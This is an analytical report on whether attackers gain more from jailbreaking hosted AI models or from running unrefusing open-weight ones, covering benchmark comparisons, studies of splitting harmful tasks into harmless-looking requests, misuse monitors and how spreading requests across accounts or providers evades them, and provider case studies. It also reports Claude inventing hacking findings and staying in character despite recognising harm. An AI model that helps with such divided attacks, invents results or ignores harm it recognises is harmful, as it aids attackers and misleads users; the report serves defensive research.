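A jailbroken closed model gives better results than an open one only if the tax doesn't use up its lead. If tampering costs the open model nothing, this means:

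Jailbreak tax < 1 − (open model's score ÷ closed model's normal score)

The table applies this to four results. One comes from the AI evaluation company Vals, which tested how well models broke into two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, achieved 81%.

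| Test | Open model | Closed model | Tax that would cancel the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GLM-5.2: 91.4% | GPT-5.5: 95.5% | 4% |
| Vals' two networks | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% | 10% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3: step 17 | Leading US models: step 28.5 | 40% |
| ExploitBench | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% | 58% |

On GPQA, the average jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 5.5% at maximum effort. A similar loss would leave GPT-5.5 slightly worse than GLM-5.2, but with the strongest automated jailbreak it would probably keep about half of its lead. On The Last Ones, a 40% loss would eliminate the closed models' advantage over K3. The average loss in the preliminary agent test was also 40%, but that test used biology tasks and an older model, so the match may be a coincidence. On ExploitBench, the closed models would stay ahead even after a 40%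 loss, scoring about 46% against K3's 32%.

If tampering lowered the open-weight model's score, the closed model could lose more of its own score to the jailbreak before its lead disappeared. For example, if tampering reduced GLM-5.2's GPQA score by a tenth, the jailbreak tax needed to cancel the closed model's lead would rise from 4% to about 14%.

The capability lost to jailbreaking can also be expressed roughly as months of model progress. Across the five tests that Zhu and colleagues used, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 averaged 76.5% at maximum effort. Opus 4.5, which came out ten weeks earlier, averaged 77.6% without a jailbreak. This comparison favours Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.5 wasn't running at maximum effort. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 both ran on ordinary settings, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 averaged 68.8% and Sonnet 4.5, which is four months older, averaged 70.2%.

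A typical jailbreak therefore sets an attacker back perhaps two to four months in capability on questions of this kind, compared with four to seven months for choosing an open model in AISI's hacking tests. The strongest jailbreak reduces capability by almost nothing, so on short questions a jailbroken closed model is usually somewhat more capable than a tampered open one. Closed models have a bigger lead on long autonomous tasks, but a jailbreak may also reduce their capability more there. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two on the same long task.

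### Abilities that a jailbreaker may not reach

The closed models' scores in these hacking tests overstate what most attackers can get. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and Vals used a restricted-access model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's ordinary safeguards stopped nearly all the exploit requests that the model completed for approved defenders.

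The same caution applies to AISI's December 2026 announcement that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network, which has strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

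Whether a jailbreak can reach a restricted ability depends on how the provider restricts it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so a good enough jailbreak of Fable could in principle give an attacker much of what Mythos offers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. If the public models lack its extra training, jailbreaking them won't provide the abilities that training added, and an attacker would need a customer's account.

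Safeguards can also leave an attacker with a weaker model, such as Opus 4.8, the fallback for blocked requests to the June version of Fable. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench with its system-level safeguards disabled, not far above K3's 32% in the joint evaluation. For an attacker who can't get past Fable's classifiers, the best open model may therefore be nearly as capable as the fallback and less likely to refuse.

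### When an open model is already good enough

An attacker needs a model that can do a particular task, and the lag in months between open and closed models doesn't show whether an open model can do it. If an open model already can, a stronger closed model may save the attacker time or money without making anything new possible. If only closed models can do the task, the lag is roughly how long defenders have before an open model can do it too. AISI describes this period as a chance for defenders to use the best closed models to prepare.

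Open models may already be able to find ordinary flaws in websites. The Israeli company A Security planted flaws in test websites and gave seven models the same leads to investigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and that no closed model in the test did better. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85. These costs cover only part of a full scan. Safeguards may also have held back some of the closed models, if A Security used the ordinary public versions. Still, somebody who wants to find flaws like these has little reason to jailbreak a closed model.

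K3 is a borderline case on The Last Ones. If it succeeds in one attempt out of ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That could be enough for work on a private copy of software, where failures have no consequences, but on a live network each failed attempt may alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues made the same distinction about gpt-oss, which they estimated would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

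OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one could match its success on Zero Energy, one of the hardest tasks, roughly between January and April 2027. It could easily take longer, since K3 hadn't matched the spring's best closed models at writing exploits. But once somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do such tasks, attackers will keep that ability even if closed models later pull further ahead.

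Nobody can give even a rough date for when an open model could take a novice through the laboratory work for a biological weapon, because researchers don't know what test score would indicate that ability. An open model could already have it despite being a year behind the best closed model, or could still be of little use despite being nearly level.

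## Using a closed and an open model together

An attacker with access to both kinds of model can use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse for the openly harmful part of a task, and send only harmless-looking questions to a stronger hosted model. If none of those questions would trigger a refusal, the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak the hosted model.

Honest users already switch between the two kinds of model for similar reasons. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face investigated a break-in by analysing more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), they first tried hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

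### The first experiments

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired hosted models that usually refuse harmful requests with weaker open-weight models that usually comply. For text and code, the hosted models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, and the open ones were Llama 2 models from Meta and models from Mistral. For images, the hosted model was OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and the open one was Stable Diffusion 1.5.

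The team compared each pair with each of its models working alone. It also had single models do every part of the divided task, to check whether any gain came from dividing the work or from using two models. For each model alone, the table gives the better of its two results.

| Task | Open model alone | Hosted model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 43% |
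| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mistral 7B: 24% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 50% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B: 11% | Claude 3 Opus: 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |

Dividing the work did not help much by itself. On the flawed-code task, Mistral 7B did worse when it split the task and handled every part itself (17%) than when it tried the whole task at once (24%). The choice of open model mattered more than that of the hosted one. Llama 2 70B reached 39% with the smallest Claude 3 model, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama reached 4% with the largest.

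These results have caveats. Claude wrote the coding and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Jones and colleagues admit that some of them struggled to judge the code without help from a model. They also made only limited attempts to jailbreak the hosted models, so they can't tell from these experiments whether combining models is easier than jailbreaking one.

### A benchmark for covert misuse

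*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has a weak model without refusals running on a private computer, and access to a strong hosted model with safeguards. The attacker wants to finish a harmful task without being refused or detected. The defender is the hosted model's provider, which sees only the questions sent to that model but can link questions from the same account.

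They measure how much the hosted model helps by subtraction:

Help gained = share of harmful tasks completed using the hosted model − share the weak model completes alone

A high success rate proves little if the weak model could have done the tasks anyway, which was true of many older tests. The team therefore kept only questions that weak models got wrong, that well-guarded models refused, and that strong models could answer when they didn't refuse. About 1% of the machine-written candidates passed, which left 50 multiple-choice questions about biology. The team also made 15 about hacking. The answer key came from agreement among three strong models, not from biologists.

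The next table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly. The last column shows the results for each hosted model paired with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

| Hosted model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Combined with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
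| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Combining models had its biggest advantage over jailbreaking when the hosted model was GPT-5, which was the hardest to jailbreak. With both Claude models it did about as well as jailbreaking, and with Gemini it did worse. Every method was limited to twelve calls to the hosted model per question, so a jailbreaker who made more calls might have narrowed the difference on GPT-5.

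The increase from 1% to 51% also overstates GPT-5's contribution. The 1% score reflects refusals, and guessing among four answers would score 25%. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it worked through the divided questions without a stronger model, so GPT-5 added roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. GPT-5 still refused about half of the questions meant to look harmless.

Combining models can also reduce accuracy, as a jailbreak does. When the hosted model would answer a question, asking it directly worked better than splitting the question up. Combining models helped less on hacking questions than on biology questions, partly because the hosted models refused fewer hacking questions.

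### Results on newer models

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used one hosted model at a time and no open-weight model, so their experiment tests only whether a hosted model will help with the pieces of a task it might refuse as a whole, which is one part of the combined route. The two tasks were producing a phishing kit, which tricks people into giving away their passwords, and making an incendiary device.

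The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one request, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each piece had its own conversation. An AI grader counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half the components on a checklist, so some successful attempts may have produced unusable output.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Dividing the task had little effect on the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied none of the six items on the incendiary checklist in any of its runs, while the older and smaller GPT-5 mini supplied two of them 97% of the time. A provider can therefore train a model to refuse at least some divided tasks, although two tasks are too few to rank the models.

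Other ways of combining models need less contact with the provider. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used a hosted model's harmless answers to improve an open-weight model. This closed about 39% of the open-weight model's gap to a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet on chemical weapons tasks, and more when a stronger hosted model supplied the answers. The attacker can then use the improved model without the provider being able to monitor it. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, in which case the provider would not see some of the search for a jailbreak.

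### Which tasks divide well

Combining models works best when the difficult part of a task is harmless and the harmful part is easy. For example, writing good software is difficult but harmless, and making it harmful afterwards takes less skill. If the most difficult step is also the most obviously dangerous, the attacker may not be able to get past it by asking a harmless question. Many tasks probably fall in between, since GPT-5 refused about half the questions.

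Long tasks are harder to divide because each piece depends on earlier ones. In Isak and Dressman's test, when each piece had its own conversation, a smaller share of the failures were refusals and a larger share happened because an early piece went wrong or a later conversation lacked information it needed. Somebody has to notice these errors and pass the right information along, which takes more work when there are more pieces.

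The weak model also has to understand enough to know what to ask and how to use the answers, though it may not need to know the subject well. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. They add that nobody seems to have tested how such a model compares with a knowledgeable one on complicated real tasks. They suspect that knowledgeable models may search more effectively, because human experts search more effectively than novices.

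A person with the right expertise could divide the task and put the answers together without an open-weight model. The open-weight model therefore adds most for people who couldn't do this themselves. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can roughly stand in for a non-expert human in such tests.

### Detection across many requests

A classifier that examines one request at a time has little evidence of an attack if every request looks harmless. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In Brown and colleagues' test, an off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the divided questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

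The defence worked better when it collected the most suspicious requests from each user's whole history and had a second model judge them together. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this raised the AUC to 0.86. But when the defence caught 90% of the harmful users, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. This held even when just 1 in 4,000 of a harmful user's requests was part of the attack, a level at which checking requests one by one was almost useless.

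Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records what the model has given each user and ignores what users say they want. Experts list the components of a known attack in advance, and the detector flags a user who has collected enough of them. It caught 75% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that assessed each conversation separately. It can't detect attacks that experts haven't listed.

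The detector's accuracy may not carry over to a real service. Going by Isak and Dressman's figures, about 95% of its flags were correct. If half of their 336 test cases were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. On a service where 1 user in 100,000 is a misuser, that error rate would produce about 4,800 false flags for each true one. A provider would have to reduce the error rate enormously or use the detector only on accounts already under suspicion.

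*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports the most encouraging detection results. Several monitors that could read the whole conversation reached an AUC of about 0.95 on divided tasks. But a monitor that saw only the latest message scored 0.90, so the pieces were probably easier to recognise than Brown and colleagues' questions. The conversations were also AI-written, and the test allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of the harmless ones.

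Pramod and colleagues also checked when the monitors first raised an alarm. Even the best monitor first raised one between the first harmful step and the completion of the task in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation that caused no direct harm. An early alarm may still stop an attacker, but a provider that acts on preparation alone will also interrupt people with innocent projects.

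#### Several accounts and several providers

All of these defences depend on the monitor receiving the related requests together. If one person spreads them over several accounts, each account may contain too little to trigger a flag. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Isak and Dressman tested this, so their detection rates apply to attackers who stay on one account.

Using more accounts also gives the provider more chances to notice a connection between them, such as a shared payment method or device. If each account independently has a 5% chance of exposing the whole group, the chance that at least one of ten accounts does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

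Identity checks can make it harder to use several accounts with one provider, but they don't reveal requests that went to a competitor. Isak and Dressman expect that an attacker who sent each piece to whichever model was least likely to refuse it would succeed more often than in their test. Each provider's records might then contain only a few ordinary questions, and the only complete record would be on the attacker's computer.

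### What happens when the capability gap narrows

A hosted model adds less as open-weight models improve, because the open model can do more of the work alone. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with stronger open-weight models:

| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

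GPT-5 added nothing to Qwen3-235B, which on its own did much better than Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 together. But a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key, which may have raised Qwen3-235B's score. Llama's large gain is misleading because the model still refused many questions. An attacker who removed those refusals would start from a higher score and probably gain less from a hosted model.

A narrower gap between the two models therefore makes combining them less valuable without making misuse less likely. The best pairs scored higher than the pairs with Qwen2.5-7B, but the open model contributed more of the result. Gemini still raised Qwen3's score by 12 points, so a hosted model can improve the results of even a strong open model, especially if the hosted model rarely refuses.

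Hosted models can also help in ways that test scores don't measure. Brown and colleagues point out that even the same model is more useful on a provider's faster hardware. Someone running Kimi K3 at home at 11 tokens per second could save weeks by sending the harmless part of a long project to a hosted service. This advantage would remain even if the capability gap closed completely.

### Why the two routes are not simple alternatives

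Treating jailbreaking and tampering as alternatives can make a hosted model's safeguards seem to contain its abilities better than they do. An attacker whose difficult questions look harmless can get useful help from Claude Fable 5 at the ordinary price, without paying for a universal jailbreak, for which FAR.AI gives a lower bound of $14,200.

Combining models is not always the best choice. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, the best pair scored 88%, while jailbreaking Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89%. An attacker who could use any of the models had little reason to combine two, except that the divided questions were harder to detect. Combining models matters more when no capable hosted model is easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI's 2026 test was closer to that situation, since it found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models tested.

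Decisions about releasing models are also harder because attackers can combine them. An open-weight model that seems too weak to be dangerous may become more useful to an attacker when a better hosted model comes out, and a well-guarded hosted model may become riskier when a better open one does. Jones and colleagues want developers to test models in combination and repeat the tests after release, because any new model could change the result.

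## Which models known attackers have used

Most organised groups in the public record used hosted models, as did most of the lone attackers known from chat logs. But much of the public record comes from the companies that run those models, so it describes in fair detail how attackers misuse Claude or ChatGPT, but includes little about what they do with models on their own computers.

### State-backed groups

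The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

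The operators chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. This was a jailbreak because Claude should have refused, but it relied on a cover story rather than an elaborate prompt of the kind FAR.AI tested. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

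The cover story worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but it reported no arrests.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and pattern of the requests, but didn't publish the data. The estimate also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because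 it urges companies to defend themselves with AI, which it sells.

A later case has better outside support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it. This time Anthropic published technical traces, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel wifi, in a July 2026 report.

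It isn't always clear whether a state is behind an operation. Anthropic also found a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations and used Claude around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products. The group collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for jobs at a security company, and the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims in China.

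Claude's safeguards often stopped part of an operation. The table covers four more cases from the 2026 report.

| Users | What they wanted | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Blocked many requests, but not all, after the cell hid its aims and divided the work |
| Three accounts linked to Chinese police and state security | Reports on dissidents and petitioners | Refused one report at first, then gave way; elsewhere did not intervene over many sessions |
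| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Surveillance software and profiles of opponents | Refused explicit profiling, but not many of the software requests |
| An Iranian malware developer | Phishing pages and spying tools | Refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but did worse on smaller pieces |

The pattern fits the experiments on divided tasks, in which models refused a harmful request more reliably than they refused its harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic banned all of these users, but the bans couldn't undo work they had already finished. The Yemeni cell had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that works offline.

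Influence operations may make even fewer requests that a safeguard would refuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to spread criticism of the United States. The operators asked ChatGPT for social media posts, code to automate logins, and help with their work reports. Many honest marketing teams ask for the same things. OpenAI learned from the work reports some of the precautions the operators took against exposure.

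### Criminals and hacktivists

Criminals have used hosted models for similar technical work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and ransomware sold by someone with only basic coding skills.

The 2026 cases are larger. Anthropic banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands payment not to publish it. In one attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. The affiliates also stole AI keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate case, a French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations connected with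 European politics and got into at least 14.

A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude that was stronger than the models on sale. More than a dozen approaches failed. An open-weight model would have been much easier to get, so this person presumably cared more about capability than about avoiding refusals. One case is weak evidence about criminals in general.

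Fraud can succeed without triggering a refusal. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on over 20 dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed how the studio made money. In a few cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and informed the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

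OpenAI has found similar users. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that used ChatGPT to develop malware, and linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to make its existing work more efficient and less error-prone.

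Improving old tactics may be the most common use of AI in crime. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), this is mostly what OpenAI's investigators saw attackers doing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development in late 2025. Anthropic found no entirely new technique in its 2026 hacking cases, but it argues that cheaper labour makes more victims worth attacking.

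### Chatbots sold as unrestricted

Criminals who don't want to deal with refusals can buy access to a chatbot advertised as having none. The seller may be reselling a hosted model together with a jailbreak, in which case the model's provider can see the buyers' requests and cancel the accounts behind the service. Or the seller may be running an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. No AI company can then shut the service down by closing an account, but the seller has to pay for hardware and can offer only what open models can do.

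An advertisement is poor evidence of which model the buyer gets. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days to Claude, a closed model, while the customers believed they were using Kimi, an open-weight one. If the allegation is right, Anthropic could examine those requests. The allegation rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot.

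There is plenty of material on services based on open models, including the openly malicious applications that 10a Labs found. These services are evidence of what their makers intended, but they don't establish that anyone used them in an attack.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed study of a terrorist group's use of AI relied on interviews rather than a provider's records. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said the group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

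Former members of Boko Haram said that both of its main factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed their questions to commanders or to the unit, whose members asked the chatbots and sent back the answers. The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Foreign trainers had visited the camps between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and teaching selected commanders to write prompts and jailbreaks. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people.

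The chatbots sometimes refused to help with weapons, explosives or attack plans, but interviewees described this as manageable. Trained members tried to get around the refusal, or asked the foreign trainers for advice, which a lone beginner would not have been able to do. If a provider blocked one account, they moved to another.

The group's gains from AI are harder to establish. Former members credited it with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure the improvement, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Some of the help was of doubtful value. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches, and that eighteen of them died in training while eight made the jump.

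The study also relies on memory, and some interviewees may have known about the AI units only secondhand. Reports disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, whereas Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with training that continued into 2025. The study doesn't assess whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards.

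The study is useful evidence on whether attackers choose hosted or open models because Juelich asked the users themselves. A group running its own model would have had no reason to hide that from her while admitting to using ChatGPT. HSToday's account of the findings mentions subscriptions, blocked accounts and several providers, but no locally run model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but anyone can also use its models through an app, which would be far easier in a camp than running a large model. The study covers one group in one region, so it may be weak evidence about attackers with better equipment.

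### Signs of open-weight models

As FAR.AI expected, some people try another model when one refuses them. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer had built a fallback to a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

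A researcher working on bird flu kept using Claude, but only two of Anthropic's weakest models, whose safeguards were less strict. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In both cases, classifiers kept the users away from Anthropic's stronger models but didn't end their work.

Other users combined hosted models with open ones, or planned to. OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to improve phishing automation, which they wanted to run on DeepSeek, according to Axios. It isn't clear whether they meant DeepSeek's own service or a private copy. Anthropic's 2026 report contains clearer examples of models running locally:

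- A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for selecting air-defence targets, and connected that software to a model on an internal network.
- A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system uses local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him.
- A team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for attack drones, each with a small language model on board. They had tested it in simulation and on circuit boards.

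Anthropic doesn't name the local models, but they are very probably open-weight, since outsiders can run them on their own hardware. In all three cases the users relied on a strong hosted model for the engineering and wanted a local model for the finished product. A local model suits a drone, which may lose its connection, and an intelligence service that doesn't want to send its files to an American company.

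None of these is a completed attack that relied mainly on an open-weight model. The attack tool that Sysdig watched in June 2026 comes closer, but it attacked only test systems. Zenity says it blocked the attack it saw on a real target.

### Why the number of cases is misleading

Anthropic learned about the local models in Mali, China and Russia because the people using them also used Claude. If they had used only a local model, they would not have appeared in Anthropic's report.

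The effect on the count can be enormous. The true ratio of local to hosted cases depends on how likely each kind is to come to light:

True local ÷ true hosted = (known local ÷ known hosted) × (chance that a hosted case becomes known ÷ chance that a local case does)

If 1 of 20 known cases involved a local model, and hosted cases were twice as likely as local ones to become known, the true ratio of local to hosted cases would be 2 to 19, and local models would account for about 10% of all cases. If hosted cases were 50 times as likely to become known, the ratio would be 50 to 19, and local models would account for about 72%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so the 20 known cases can't show whether local use is rare or the norm.

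The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they aren't typical. It published a few dozen cases but banned millions of accounts in the same period. Claude appears more often in this section than ChatGPT or Gemini partly because Anthropic publishes long case studies, so this isn't evidence that attackers prefer Claude.

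A lack of reported cases can mislead in the same way. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos to include in the report. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason. But Fable had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic could not have reported an attacker who got past Fable's safeguards unnoticed.

Investigators discover some attacks through the code or the victim. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believes somebody developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the developers don't yet know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. Google doesn't believe the attacker used Google's Gemini model, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which quotes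 Fortune. If Google is right, the attacker could have used any other model, hosted or open. Even a security team that has the exploit may be unable to tell which model helped to write it.

### Evidence that could reveal the true shares

Seized computers would be the best source if investigators checked all of them for local models and recorded when they found none. If the police examined 100 computers from hacking cases and found no local models, the true share of such suspects with local models would probably be below about 3%, by the rule of three. This result would apply only to people who get caught, and it could understate how many attackers use local models, since those who do may be harder to catch.

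When malware uses a model while it runs, investigators can identify the model from the malware itself. If the malware contacts a hosted service, it has to include the service's address and some form of key, which the provider may be able to trace. If it carries a small open-weight model, investigators have a copy of the model. Ordinary malware that an attacker only wrote with a chatbot's help doesn't contain this evidence.

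Studies of criminal forums could show what people sell, what they ask for and which models they complain about. Researchers would have to buy access to the advertised products and test them, because the advertisements are unreliable. Forums attract people who trade, so these studies would reveal less about state agencies or groups that keep to themselves.

Interviews like those in Juelich's study avoid the bias in providers' records and can show why a group chose one model over another. But 27 people from a single conflict are too few to settle the question for terrorists, let alone for criminals. Interviewing convicted hackers and fraudsters would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether they ever tried an open-weight model, and why they kept using it or gave up.

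## Which route pays for which attacker

The public record can't show how attackers divide between hosted and open-weight models, because many who use a local model never appear in it. Another approach is to ask what each route would be worth to a given attacker. A simple model does this with five quantities:

Value of a route = qV − K − dL

Here q is the chance that the route yields working help, and V is what that help is worth to the attacker. K is the money and labour the route takes, d is the chance that the attacker is identified, and L is what they would lose if identified. An attacker who calculates the overall value of each route takes the one with the higher value, or neither if both are negative. For someone who wants to cause harm and doesn't care about money, V is the most they would pay for the help.

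Defenders can affect every term. Refusal training and classifiers lower q and raise K, while monitoring and identity checks raise d. Courts and police have the most influence over L. V falls when likely victims protect themselves better, for instance by fixing flaws in their software.

### Crime economics and safety cases

The formula is a simple case of one from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders need not differ from other people in their basic motivation, only in their benefits and costs. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, the expected gain is:

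p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf

Y is the income from the offence, p is the chance of conviction, and f is the punishment expressed in money. Replacing Y with qV − K, p with d, and f with L gives the model above.

In the simple model, doubling d deters an attacker exactly as much as doubling L. Becker's full version also allows for attitudes to risk. A higher chance of conviction then deters more than an equally large increase in punishment if offenders like risk, and less if they dislike it. He cites two studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. If the same were true of AI misuse, catching more misusers would deter more than punishing them harder. But those studies date from the 1960s, and nobody has run a similar one on people who misuse language models.

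A second relative of the model is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could make one for the safeguards on a hosted model. Red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need to get each one answered. The developer then assumes that an attacker has the same chance of success as with an unguarded model, but only after a longer time:

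Time with safeguards = time without safeguards + time spent evading them

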